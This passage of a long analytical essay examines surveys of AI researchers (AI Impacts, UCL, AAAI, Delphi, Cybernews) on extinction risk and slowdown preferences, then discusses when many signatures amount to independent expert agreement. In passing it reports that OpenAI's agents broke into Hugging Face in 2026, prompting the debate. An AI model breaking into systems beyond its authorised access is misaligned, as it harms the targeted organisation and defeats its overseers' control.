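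AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 with the same six venues but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a detailed account on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, it sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* wrongly calls this the largest survey of AI researchers "at the time"; the project's previous survey was much bigger.

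*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a team at University College London ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team used arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. It invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from researchers who had written papers posted in four AI categories between January 2020 and February 2024, and offered no payment. This sampling frame is wider than AI Impacts' because it includes scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

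The London team analysed 4,260 responses, equal to 4.3% of the invitations it sent, compared with 8% for AI Impacts in December 2024. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey.

Neither team reached many people at the frontier companies. In the London sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts also thinks it has too few frontier researchers, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences where it finds respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues write as if their respondents were the people closest to the technology. That would have been fair ten years ago, but today an academic who studies image recognition may know no more about an unreleased Anthropic model than an ordinary customer does. The big surveys and the July letter therefore describe two groups that hardly overlap,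 so a finding about one cannot refute a claim about the other.

Several smaller surveys cover other groups. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published answers from 475 people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 international experts in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety gave estimates of extinction risk.

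Only one of these surveys came after the attack on Hugging Face. The online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, and more than half wanted to either slow it or stop it altogether, according to Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026).

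| Survey | Who could take part | When | Answers | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2023, from Grace and colleagues | Recent authors at six leading AI venues | 5–24 October 2023 | 2,778 | Chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| | | | | Best speed for AI over the next five years | Slower 35%, current 27%, faster 38% |
| University College London, from O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers on arXiv, 2020–2024 | 20 June–22 July 2024 | 4,260 | "AI should be developed as quickly as possible" | About 40% disagree, 29% agree |
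| | | | | Balance of benefits and risks | 87% say benefits outweigh or equal risks, 9% say risks outweigh benefits |
| | | | | Greatest single worry about AI | Existential risk 3.4% |
| AI Impacts 2024, from Portfolio | Authors at the same six venues | December 2024 | 1,580 | Chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| | | | | Best speed for AI over the next five years | Slower 34%, current 29%, faster 34% |
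| AAAI, from O’Donovan and colleagues | Members of the society | Published 2025 | 475 | Will scaling up current methods produce human-level AI? | 76% say unlikely or very unlikely |
| Delphi study, from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Invited international experts | Late 2025 | 272 | Chance that each of 24 risks turns catastrophic by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of them |
| Safety leaders | Leaders in AI safety | February 2026 | 59 | Chance of extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | Median 25% |
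| Cybernews, from Playtech and Sandle | Authors of AI papers | 1–9 October 2026 | 103 | What should happen to frontier development? | Nearly 40% slow it, more than half slow or stop it |

### How fast researchers want AI to go

AI Impacts has come closest to asking whether researchers want a slowdown. It asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and offered five answers from much slower to much faster. In December 2024, 34% chose a slower pace, 34% chose a faster one, and 29% were happy with the current speed. Someone could therefore accurately report either that more than 60% did not want AI to speed up or that more than 60% did not want it to slow down.

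Respondents were asked to assume that a change of speed "affects all projects equally". Someone who would welcome a slower pace everywhere but fears that China would ignore an agreement could therefore choose "slower". The 34% who chose "faster" cannot all have been thinking about rivals, so many must believe that quicker progress is better for people, perhaps because of the diseases it might cure.

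But a researcher can prefer a slower pace without supporting any way of achieving it, and someone content with the current speed could still have signed the July letter.

The answers changed little between the two surveys. The share wanting a slower pace was 35% in 2023 and 34% in 2024, while the share wanting a faster one fell from 38% to 34%. AI Impacts puts many of its questions to only some respondents, and 675 people answered this one in 2023. If about the same proportion saw it in 2024, about 400 people answered it, and chance alone could move each share by four or five points. The clearest change was in the share wanting AI to go much slower, which rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024.

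Responses to the London survey seem more cautious, with about four in ten disagreeing that AI "should be developed as quickly as possible" and 29% agreeing. But the four in ten shouldn't be counted as supporters of a slowdown, because someone who likes the present pace and opposes any attempt to reduce it could also reject maximum speed.

O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 51% of respondents thought artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was inevitable. These respondents were much more likely than the rest to want AI as quickly as possible. But 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think such AI inevitable. The eager and the worried may be different people who share a forecast. Either way, persuading more researchers that powerful AI is coming would not necessarily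 persuade them to slow it down.

Researchers come much closer to agreeing that AI safety needs more research. In December 2024, 72% of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more or much more of it, compared with 70% the year before. Of the requests campaigners have made since 2023, funding safety research has the strongest claim to majority support among researchers, and it is one of the few that would not slow AI development.

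### What the 10% measures

The 10% estimate is usually quoted without its full history. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about extinction in four ways. One random group of respondents got the general question, which asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Another group got the same question limited to the next hundred years, and a third estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause such a disaster. Everyone also divided 100 percentage points among five possible outcomes of AI that outperforms people at every task, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

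The median was 5% for three of these and 10% for the version about control. These answers cannot all be right as probabilities, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could ruin humanity and so cannot be likelier than all the ways combined. The groups were random, so a difference in their general outlook is unlikely to explain the gap. More probably, mentioning a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine, and people gave it a higher number.

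Forecasts of AI progress show the same weakness on a larger scale. In 2023 respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In December 2024 the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. Grace and colleagues report such gaps and say they do not know what causes them.

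By then the median answer to the general extinction question had risen from 5% to 10%, so campaigners who cite 10% are quoting a real result. According to Portfolio, when AI Impacts pooled the answers to the three versions that mention disempowerment, 51% of 1,489 people gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The doubling exaggerates how much opinion moved. People tend to answer in round numbers, often 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when very few people change their minds. If 51 of 101 researchers say 5% and the other 50 say 10%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%. It doubles if a single researcher moves from 5% to 10%. Something like this seems to have happened. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents already gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. The mean answer to the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, about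 an eighth.

A median of 10% also hides how far apart researchers' estimates are. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a survey from December 2024, apparently the same one, in which a quarter of researchers put the danger at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". That goes a little too far, because these figures imply that about three-quarters of researchers gave at least 1%, and most people would refuse to board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. Still, even within the middle half of researchers, one estimate can be 25 times another.

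Headlines also often drop the second half of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that newspapers covering the 2023 results said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The respondents had estimated the chance of either extinction or some permanent disempowerment about as bad. A respondent could give a 10% chance to people surviving comfortably under permanent machine rule and almost none to extinction. Grace accepts that nobody knows how respondents divided their estimates between the two. She thinks the share for literal extinction may well be low, since some respondents wrote in other disasters when given the chance.

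In December 2024, about one in ten authors at leading AI conferences responded to a survey on AI risk. The typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or comparable disempowerment at 10%.

Who answers can matter more than how the question is worded. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University answered a version of AI Impacts' general question before hearing any of the speakers. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and according to the paper, this probably explains much of the difference.

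The 59 safety leaders also chose the subject, as a career. Their median of 25% is two and a half times that of AI Impacts' respondents, though their question ended at 2100 and AI Impacts' general question had no end date. About a quarter of the conference authors gave at least as high a figure, so a journalist who quotes a typical safety leader is reporting a view held by a large minority of AI researchers, though not the typical one.

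### How 3% and 5% can both be true

The London team asked its respondents an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI, then sorted all 3,718 answers into categories by hand. Malicious use was the most common concern (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

This result can be consistent with that of AI Impacts, whose respondents gave a median of 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024 for the chance of a disaster of roughly that kind, because the London team asked for people's greatest worry while AI Impacts asked for the probability of one outcome. For example, a researcher might think AI is already spreading false information at every election and has a 5% chance of destroying humanity at some point. If the London team asks for her greatest worry, she may well write "misinformation", because it is certain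 and happening now. That would put her among the 97% who did not name extinction. With the same beliefs, she would give AI Impacts a probability of 5%, which matches the 2023 median.

AI Impacts also asked its respondents how much concern other dangers deserved over the next thirty years. In December 2024, 83% said the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said it of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The same respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 10%, but they ranked misinformation well ahead of rogue AI as a concern. Researchers ranked their worries similarly in both surveys.

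The 3% figure also depends on how finely the London team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%), which many people who worry about extinction would group together. Added to existential risk, they come to 12%, which would be larger than any single category in the team's list. That total is an upper limit, because an answer could belong to as many as three categories and some of the answers hardly express fear. One person under "advanced AI" wrote that "the most interesting one is AGI". The true share of people worried mainly about losing control of AI must lie between 4% and 12%.

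In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because more people mentioned control or alignment. Her main conclusion still holds if those answers are combined with the ones about extinction, because the misuse categories should then be combined too. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, at least twice the share that mentioned extinction, control or alignment. Some of the misuse answers are hard to interpret. A person who wrote that AI "can be misused in the wrong hands" may have been thinking of exam cheating or an engineered virus.

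According to the London paper's abstract, only 3% of researchers "prioritise" existential risks. That wording overstates the finding, because researchers were asked only about their greatest worry. The result would still be 3% if half the field ranked extinction second.

The other 97% may still include supporters of a slowdown, because people can want one for many reasons. A researcher who fears mass unemployment might want more time for workers to retrain, and one who fears misinformation might want regulators to catch up. The London team found that only 1.6% of respondents worried most about how rapidly the technology was developing, and 1.0% worried most that progress might stall.

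The 87% of researchers who see benefits at least as great as the risks include both those who think the benefits are greater and those who think the two are evenly matched. Even someone in the first group might prefer a slower pace if they thought it would avoid more of the risks and keep most of the benefits. Researchers are more positive than the British public, of whom 57% gave one of those two answers and 28% thought the risks were greater, but that doesn't mean researchers are unworried.

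Many AI researchers are both hopeful and worried about AI, so they can't be sorted neatly into optimists and doomers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% thought that AI better than people at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. O'Donovan and colleagues report that a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues found that the largest group, about 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

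### Whether to ask researchers for odds

The London team chose not to ask for probabilities because it thinks doing so is a mistake. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They also argue that asking for the probability of extinction imposes a particular view of what matters, leaves little room for people who think about risk differently, and hides the uncertainty and variety that are normal in a science. They add that AI Impacts itself focuses on existential risk. They would rather ask researchers an open question about what worries them.

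Grace defended the surveys in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She concedes that the answers vary so widely that most respondents must be fairly inaccurate, and says readers should treat the results as rough estimates. But she thinks the surveys are still worth having. Even if every number is a guess, they show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, which people used to deny and which would be reassuring to rule out. She also argues that governments cannot avoid guessing, because regulating AI and leaving it alone are both bets on how the future will go. She would rather have the guesses of thousands of informed people in the open than rely on the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

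Grace is largely right to reject the charge that the survey allows only one picture of risk. AI Impacts asks about a wide range of dangers, including misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control, and half of its respondents see those questions before anything mentions extinction. The probability question also shows how much researchers disagree. A quarter of them answered 1% or below, and another quarter answered 25% or above. This spread is one of the clearest published measures of their disagreement, and it is lost only when someone quotes the median alone.

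She also checked whether people who fear AI are more likely to take part. She looked separately at respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who presumably cared less about the subject. Their median for extinction or disempowerment in 2023 was 5%, the same as everyone else's. In 2022 she had also sent invitations with the names and logos of different organisations and saw no consistent effect on who replied, although she says this was not a careful experiment. These results make it unlikely that committed campaigners produced the 5% median, but they don't rule out other differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't.

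A more awkward objection is that people's estimates of small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one earlier study, researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The estimates were almost a million times lower than those given as percentages. Someone who answers 5% may therefore mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace replies that a person who wanted to express a tiny chance would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5, and that only one study has found such a large effect. Her first point is good, but an effect that large, even in one study, makes a figure like 10% too unreliable to use in calculating what a slowdown is worth.

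Grace in turn criticized the London team's survey, noting that its response rate was much lower than hers, that the team reported no effort to find out who had failed to reply, and that it had discarded about a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues have since written that they kept only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked a consent box, which may explain many of the discarded ones. They also accept that people who care about the subject were probably more likely to answer, so their survey is open to the same doubt as Grace's.

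The London team's objections to AI Impacts matter much less on the question of speed, because a preferred pace is a value judgement as well as a forecast. A researcher who has no idea how likely extinction is can still know that she would feel better if everyone took more time. Both teams asked about speed, and neither found a majority for slowing down or for going as fast as possible. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the London team's report from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, lists as its first finding that researchers "do not speak with one voice".

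### Smaller panels, and what they can add

The AAAI survey's results mostly support people who doubt that superintelligence is close. Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. If they are right, today's companies may stall before they reach the most dangerous systems, and a slowdown is less urgent. But the question was only about scaling, so a respondent could think bigger models won't be enough and still expect somebody to find the missing idea next year, particularly if AI helps to look for it.

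The same survey found that 77% would give priority to AI with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", while 23% preferred the direct pursuit of general intelligence. The 77% figure is weak evidence of support for caution, because hardly anybody favours unacceptable risks. Altman and LeCun, who disagree about nearly everything relevant to this question, could both have chosen the first option.

The experts in the Delphi study sound much more worried. They judged that if the world carried on as usual, 18 of 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of becoming catastrophic between 2025 and 2030. But their definition of a catastrophe was far milder than extinction. It included more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion, which a bad enough cyberattack could cause without killing anyone. With practical safeguards in place, they expected only five risks to stay above 10%, including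 weapons, cyberattacks, environmental harm and unemployment. They gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for acting. These findings strongly support safeguards, but someone could accept all of them and still want AI development to speed up.

The Delphi method also makes this study a poor test of whether experts agree independently. It is designed to let participants learn from one another between rounds, so some of their agreement by the third round may come from seeing what the others thought.

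### What researchers have thought since the summer of 2026

Nearly all of this evidence is older than the events that started the present argument. AI Impacts' newest data come from December 2024, 19 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the London survey is older. The AAAI and Delphi surveys were over by the end of 2025, and the safety leaders answered in February 2026. When newspapers reported AI Impacts' results in the autumn of 2026, alongside recent resignations and warnings, readers could easily have taken them for a response to the crisis. The age of the figures makes them less important for the question of whether to slow down now, because Amodei changed his advice in response to what happened in 2026 and other researchers may have changed their minds too. Portfolio gave the date of the survey but said that its age did not make the figures less important.

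The Cybernews poll is the only one here that could have detected such a change, and it seems to show one. More than half of respondents wanted to slow or stop frontier development, compared with the 34% who preferred a slower pace in December 2024. But the poll had only 103 respondents, so the nearly 40% who wanted to slow down were about 40 people. Even if Cybernews had chosen respondents perfectly at random, the true share who wanted to slow down could easily be anywhere from 30% to 49%, and the true share who wanted to slow or stop could be only 43%.

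That would still be more than 34%, so sampling error probably does not explain the whole difference. But the two surveys had different respondents and different questions. Cybernews asked what should happen to the most advanced systems, while AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general, and a researcher who wants faster progress in her own field might still be glad to see OpenAI slow down. An online poll a few weeks after Amodei's essay may also have attracted people with strong feelings about it.

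The rest of the poll is as mixed as the older surveys. Playtech reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29.1% expected it to be bad. About a quarter thought AI systems could already improve themselves with little human help, and 52.4% thought human-level AI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Most thought the main dangers lay in how people would use AI, much as the London respondents had two years earlier.

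No large survey of AI researchers conducted since July 2026 appears to have been published yet. Even if AI Impacts repeated its question about speed word for word, the new answers would be hard to compare with the old ones, because respondents judge speed relative to the current pace. If Amodei is right that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer, a researcher who was content with the pace of December 2024 and still prefers it would now have to answer "slower".

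## When many names amount to independent agreement

Until someone surveys the field again, there is little evidence of what AI researchers think now except letters and their signatures. A letter shows only who agreed to sign, and how much it reveals about other researchers depends on who didn't sign and how many of the signers made up their own minds.

### The people a list leaves out

Employees who didn't sign the July letter may have disagreed with it, never seen it, agreed but feared for a promotion, or meant to sign and forgot. The list of signatures doesn't show which. If Andrew Trask was right that about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, the share who agreed with the letter could be anything from 4% to 100%.

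Even the 4% depends on who is counted. The letter is about research, so technical staff would make a fairer total than all staff, but the letter's website doesn't give headcounts. If Anthropic hypothetically had 1,000 technical staff and 5,000 employees overall, its 533 first-day signers would be more than half of the first total but only about a tenth of the second. The list is better evidence about Anthropic than about the industry, because Anthropic supplied 47% of the names that day, compared with 17% from Google, a far bigger company.

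Participation in the London survey was about as low, since O'Donovan and colleagues analysed replies from 4.3% of the researchers they invited. But a survey, unlike a letter, also records disagreement, and 29% of respondents wanted AI developed as quickly as possible.

### What a low response rate leaves open

About 40% of the London respondents, or 1.7% of the people the team invited, disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. If we generously assume that all of them want a slowdown, support among the invited researchers could be anywhere from about 2% to about 97%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply.

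Neither extreme is likely, but even a twofold difference in willingness to answer, which nobody would notice from outside, could turn a large minority into a small one or into a majority. If supporters of a slowdown were twice as likely to answer as other researchers, each of their replies should count for half as much. The 40 supporters in every hundred respondents become 20, against 60 others, and true support is 20 out of 80, or 25%. If the other researchers were twice as likely to answer, the 60 become 30, and true support is 40 out of 70, or 57%.

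By the same arithmetic, AI Impacts' finding that neither a slower nor a faster pace had majority support in December 2024 holds up better. Only 34% of its respondents preferred a slower pace, so most of the field could have wanted one only if everyone else was nearly twice as likely to reply. That is possible, but people who distrust these surveys usually suspect the opposite, that worried researchers are more eager to answer. A majority for going faster would also have required a bias of about the same size.

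A low response rate does not necessarily make a survey wrong. If most people ignored the London team because they get too much email, the few who answered could closely resemble the rest. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that another survey of AI scientists had a similar response rate, but that does not rule out bias, because two surveys that miss the same people will be wrong in the same way. They also describe their survey as a convenience sample, meaning they recruited people who were practical to reach, and they offered it only in English. Among respondents who named a country, 8% worked in China and 25% in the United States. The survey therefore provides very little evidence of what developers in China think, and no worldwide slowdown would work without them.

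### A thousand opinions or ten

*Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the mathematical case for trusting a majority over an individual. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. He assumed that all members have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that each is right or wrong independently of the others. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

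Condorcet's theorem applies to votes, but people can only sign a letter, not vote against it. The theorem also requires a question with a correct answer, even if nobody knows it yet, such as whether AI will soon advance beyond our ability to control it. Whether a safer future is worth a later cure for cancer is partly a matter of values, on which a larger group has no special authority.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. People who vote in secret and never speak to one another can still rely on the same evidence. If everyone at a company sees the same internal chart showing that AI is speeding up research, and the chart is wrong, they will tend to make the same mistake, however many of them there are.

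People who have all seen the same chart may still make separate mistakes in reading it, so their judgments may be independent given that shared evidence. But Condorcet's theorem would then require each of them to be right more often than not even when the chart is misleading, which is too much to expect. Dietrich (2008) considered several interpretations of the probabilities involved and found none that justified both of the theorem's assumptions at once. Larger groups can still be more reliable than smaller ones, but they don't become infallible.

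Shared errors limit how much accuracy a group gains by adding people. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, their errors are typically the same size, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average estimate is then only as accurate as the average from n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) people with unrelated errors. For the 1,171 people who had signed the July letter when its organisers updated the count, the formula gives about 92 if the correlation is 0.01 and about 10 if it is 0.1.

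| People who agree | Worth, if correlation is 0 | Worth, if correlation is 0.01 | Worth, if correlation is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,171 | 1,171 | 92 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10 |

These values are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation among the signers and a signature isn't a numerical estimate. But the pattern is general. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that each additional source can quickly become almost worthless. If the correlation were 0.1, the last thousand signers of the July letter would together add less than one independent opinion.

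Ten independent experts raising the same alarm would still be strong evidence that it was justified. If each were twice as likely to raise it when it was justified as when it was not, all ten raising it would multiply the odds that it was justified by about a thousand. But this assumes that nobody chose the ten because they were alarmed. If they were the only ones alarmed out of a hundred experts, the other ninety would be evidence that the alarm was not justified.

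Not all contact between experts does this kind of damage, as the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) explains in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* He imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, however many disciples there are. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

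Suppose a chief scientist would warn of a danger 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. Her warning then multiplies the odds of danger by four. If a colleague backs half her warnings regardless of whether they are correct, his support doesn't change the odds any further. But if he checks the logs himself, and backs her 90% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong, her warning and his support together multiply the odds by twelve. His support can add evidence even if he got the idea from her, as long as he might have caught her mistake.

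In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and argues that the formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Followers might count for something, because people choose whom to follow. If the engineers who work beside a chief scientist every day trust her judgment, an outsider has some reason to trust it too, though the engineers' trust doesn't directly show that the danger is real.

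### Following the people ahead

People can copy one another for sensible reasons and still all be wrong. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) describe what they call an informational cascade, in which someone who has watched others act does best to follow them, whatever her own information suggests.

Suppose researchers decide one at a time whether to sign a warning. Each has private evidence that points the right way two times in three, and each can see the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. The first follows her own evidence. The second follows his, but tosses a coin if it conflicts with her decision. If both sign, the third should sign even if her own evidence is reassuring, because their two decisions outweigh it. Every later researcher is in the same position. Likewise, two refusals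 at the start would set off a run of refusals.

In this example the crowd settles on the wrong answer about 29% of the time. A single researcher would be wrong 33% of the time, so the other 999 have hardly helped. If all 1,000 had pooled their evidence, they would almost never have been wrong. A little new public evidence can also reverse a cascade, because the cascade rests on what a few people knew at the start.

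A public cascade can't explain most of the signatures on the July letter. The letter had 1,134 names on its first day and eventually 1,386, so at least four in five signers joined before the list came out or within hours of it. But a cascade could have started in private if the organisers told people which of their colleagues had already signed. Signers also have a lot of evidence of their own, so they are less likely to ignore it than the researchers in the example.

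A comment by Stephanie Chan of Google on the letter's website mixes the two kinds of reason. She gave first-hand evidence when she described her repeated surprise at how fast AI advanced. But she also wrote that many prominent leaders in AI, including Demis Hassabis, had publicly supported the ability to slow down. Someone who has already heard from Hassabis would be counting his opinion twice if they also counted Chan's mention of it.

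### Hidden doubts and hidden fears

In a cascade, people sincerely change their minds. People may also say what they don't believe, or keep quiet about what they do believe, under social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran named this preference falsification.

Experts sometimes appear more united than they are. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller (2013) recounts how leading geneticists drafted a 1956 report for the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation. They disagreed seriously about what dose was safe, but they presented a united front because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty. AI researchers who want politicians to act face a similar temptation to hide their disagreements.

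Pressure at AI companies can push employees either to sign or to stay silent. Anthropic's chief executive signed the July letter, so an employee there who thought the concerns overblown might have signed to fit in. A frightened employee at a company with an unsympathetic boss might have kept quiet. Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that Musk's company was missing from the list, which could mean that nobody there was worried or that nobody dared to say so. Outsiders tend to notice only the explanation that fits what they already believe.

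A public statement can also reveal opinions that people already held privately. The Center for AI Safety designed its one-sentence 2023 statement for researchers who had kept their fears to themselves, and each signature made it a little easier for the next person to speak up. A sudden rush of signatures may therefore mean that people are adopting a new fear from one another or that they are admitting to one they already had. The signers' earlier statements can sometimes help distinguish the two. Someone who wrote about the danger years ago, as Altman and Musk did, is unlikely to have got the idea from a letter in 2026.

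Confidential surveys give people less reason to pretend, but the large ones reached very few employees of frontier companies, where the pressure to pretend is probably strongest.

### As many names against a climate treaty

Climate science shows the problem with reading a petition as if it were a survey. In 1998 an American group began collecting signatures for what became the Oregon Petition. Its signers urged the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and declared that there was no convincing evidence that such gases would cause catastrophic warming. More than 31,000 Americans with science degrees eventually signed. The March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI had 31,810 signers by August 2026, so anyone who finds one of these numbers persuasive on its own should find the other equally persuasive.

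Millions of Americans had degrees that qualified them to sign the Oregon Petition, most of the signers were not climate scientists, and nobody counted refusals. Naomi Oreskes used a better method, which Miller describes in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. She searched a database of scientific papers for the phrase "global climate change", sorted the abstracts by the position they took, and found none that were sceptical. Because she began with everyone who had published on the subject, a sceptic with a published paper could have shown up in her results.

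A weakness of her method is that somebody has to decide what each abstract means, and another researcher might sort them differently. Shwed and Bearman tried to avoid this by using a computer to find clusters in the network of citations between papers, assuming that scientists mostly cite work they agree with. Critics replied that the clusters change when one separates supportive citations from critical ones, which again requires a person to read the papers.

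Nobody could settle the argument about slowing AI by counting abstracts, because most AI papers don't address the pace of development and some of the most important evidence is unpublished inside a few companies. A slowdown is also a policy, so agreement on the science wouldn't settle it. Oreskes could show that climate scientists agreed that people were warming the planet, but that agreement didn't determine how high a carbon tax should be. A similar count in AI might one day show that researchers agree AI is speeding up its own development, but they could still disagree about a treaty.

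### Choosing between experts who disagree

Most readers can't check the technical claims themselves, so they have to choose whom to believe. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the experts' arguments, their track records, their interests and biases, how many other experts agree with them, and what those other experts think of their competence.

A layperson can't judge a technical argument directly but can notice whether one side keeps answering objections while the other doesn't. Neither side has clearly won by that measure. People who fear extinction have no agreed method for estimating its probability. Those who expect slow adoption to protect us have no very good answer to the objection that AI companies can use their own models immediately.

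The number of experts who agree matters only if they are reliable and partly independent. Goldman says he would not trust creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists. Credentials help even less in this debate, because Hinton and Bengio shared a Turing Award with LeCun, who disagrees with them about AI risk.

To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those funded by drug companies. That gap could have arisen without anyone lying. Goldman worries more about a bias that affects a whole field, because the other experts an outsider might consult will share it.

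He thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there that day can check the prediction. By this test, the heads of AI companies do well on the speed of AI progress, since Benjamin Todd found their recent forecasts the closest, but nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

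*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It proposes giving up on Goldman's problem because assessing rival experts won't reliably lead a layperson from doubt to a better-justified opinion. The AI debate lends this some support, since Goldman's tests favour different sides and a reader could easily pick whichever test supports the side she already prefers. The tests are more useful for ruling out bad reasons, such as a long list of names, than for deciding which side is right.

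### When knowledge is the best explanation

Miller asks when someone who can't check a claim may conclude that it is true because a whole field of experts agrees on it. He answers that knowledge must be the best explanation of their agreement, and he considers other possible explanations. The experts may have been lucky, like a person who reads the right time from a stopped clock. Something, such as a shared prejudice, may have systematically misled them. Or they may have agreed for reasons unconnected with the truth, as the geneticists did in 1956.

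People who call the AI warnings coordinated positioning usually have that last possibility in mind. Miller's account makes the accusation more precise. Plenty of honest people coordinate, but coordination becomes a problem when they would have said the same thing whatever the evidence showed.

Miller proposes three conditions for ruling out the other explanations: social calibration, apparent consilience of evidence, and social diversity. A group can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

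Social calibration means the experts use their main terms in the same way and accept the same standards of evidence. The 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo produced a consensus document. According to one account Miller cites, it succeeded largely because it left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation, which let governments act as if they agreed.

Consilience means that different kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. Miller asks only that they appear to support it, because scientists have no single accepted way of weighing one kind of evidence against another. But the experts must not ignore or suppress evidence that seems to contradict the conclusion.

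He adds diversity because the evidence itself can have a hidden common source. Suppose laboratory and population studies all show that passive smoking is harmless, and you then learn that tobacco companies helped pay for all of them. You would trust the conclusion less, even though the studies had not changed. You would want to hear from scientists with no ties to the industry, and from non-smokers as well as smokers.

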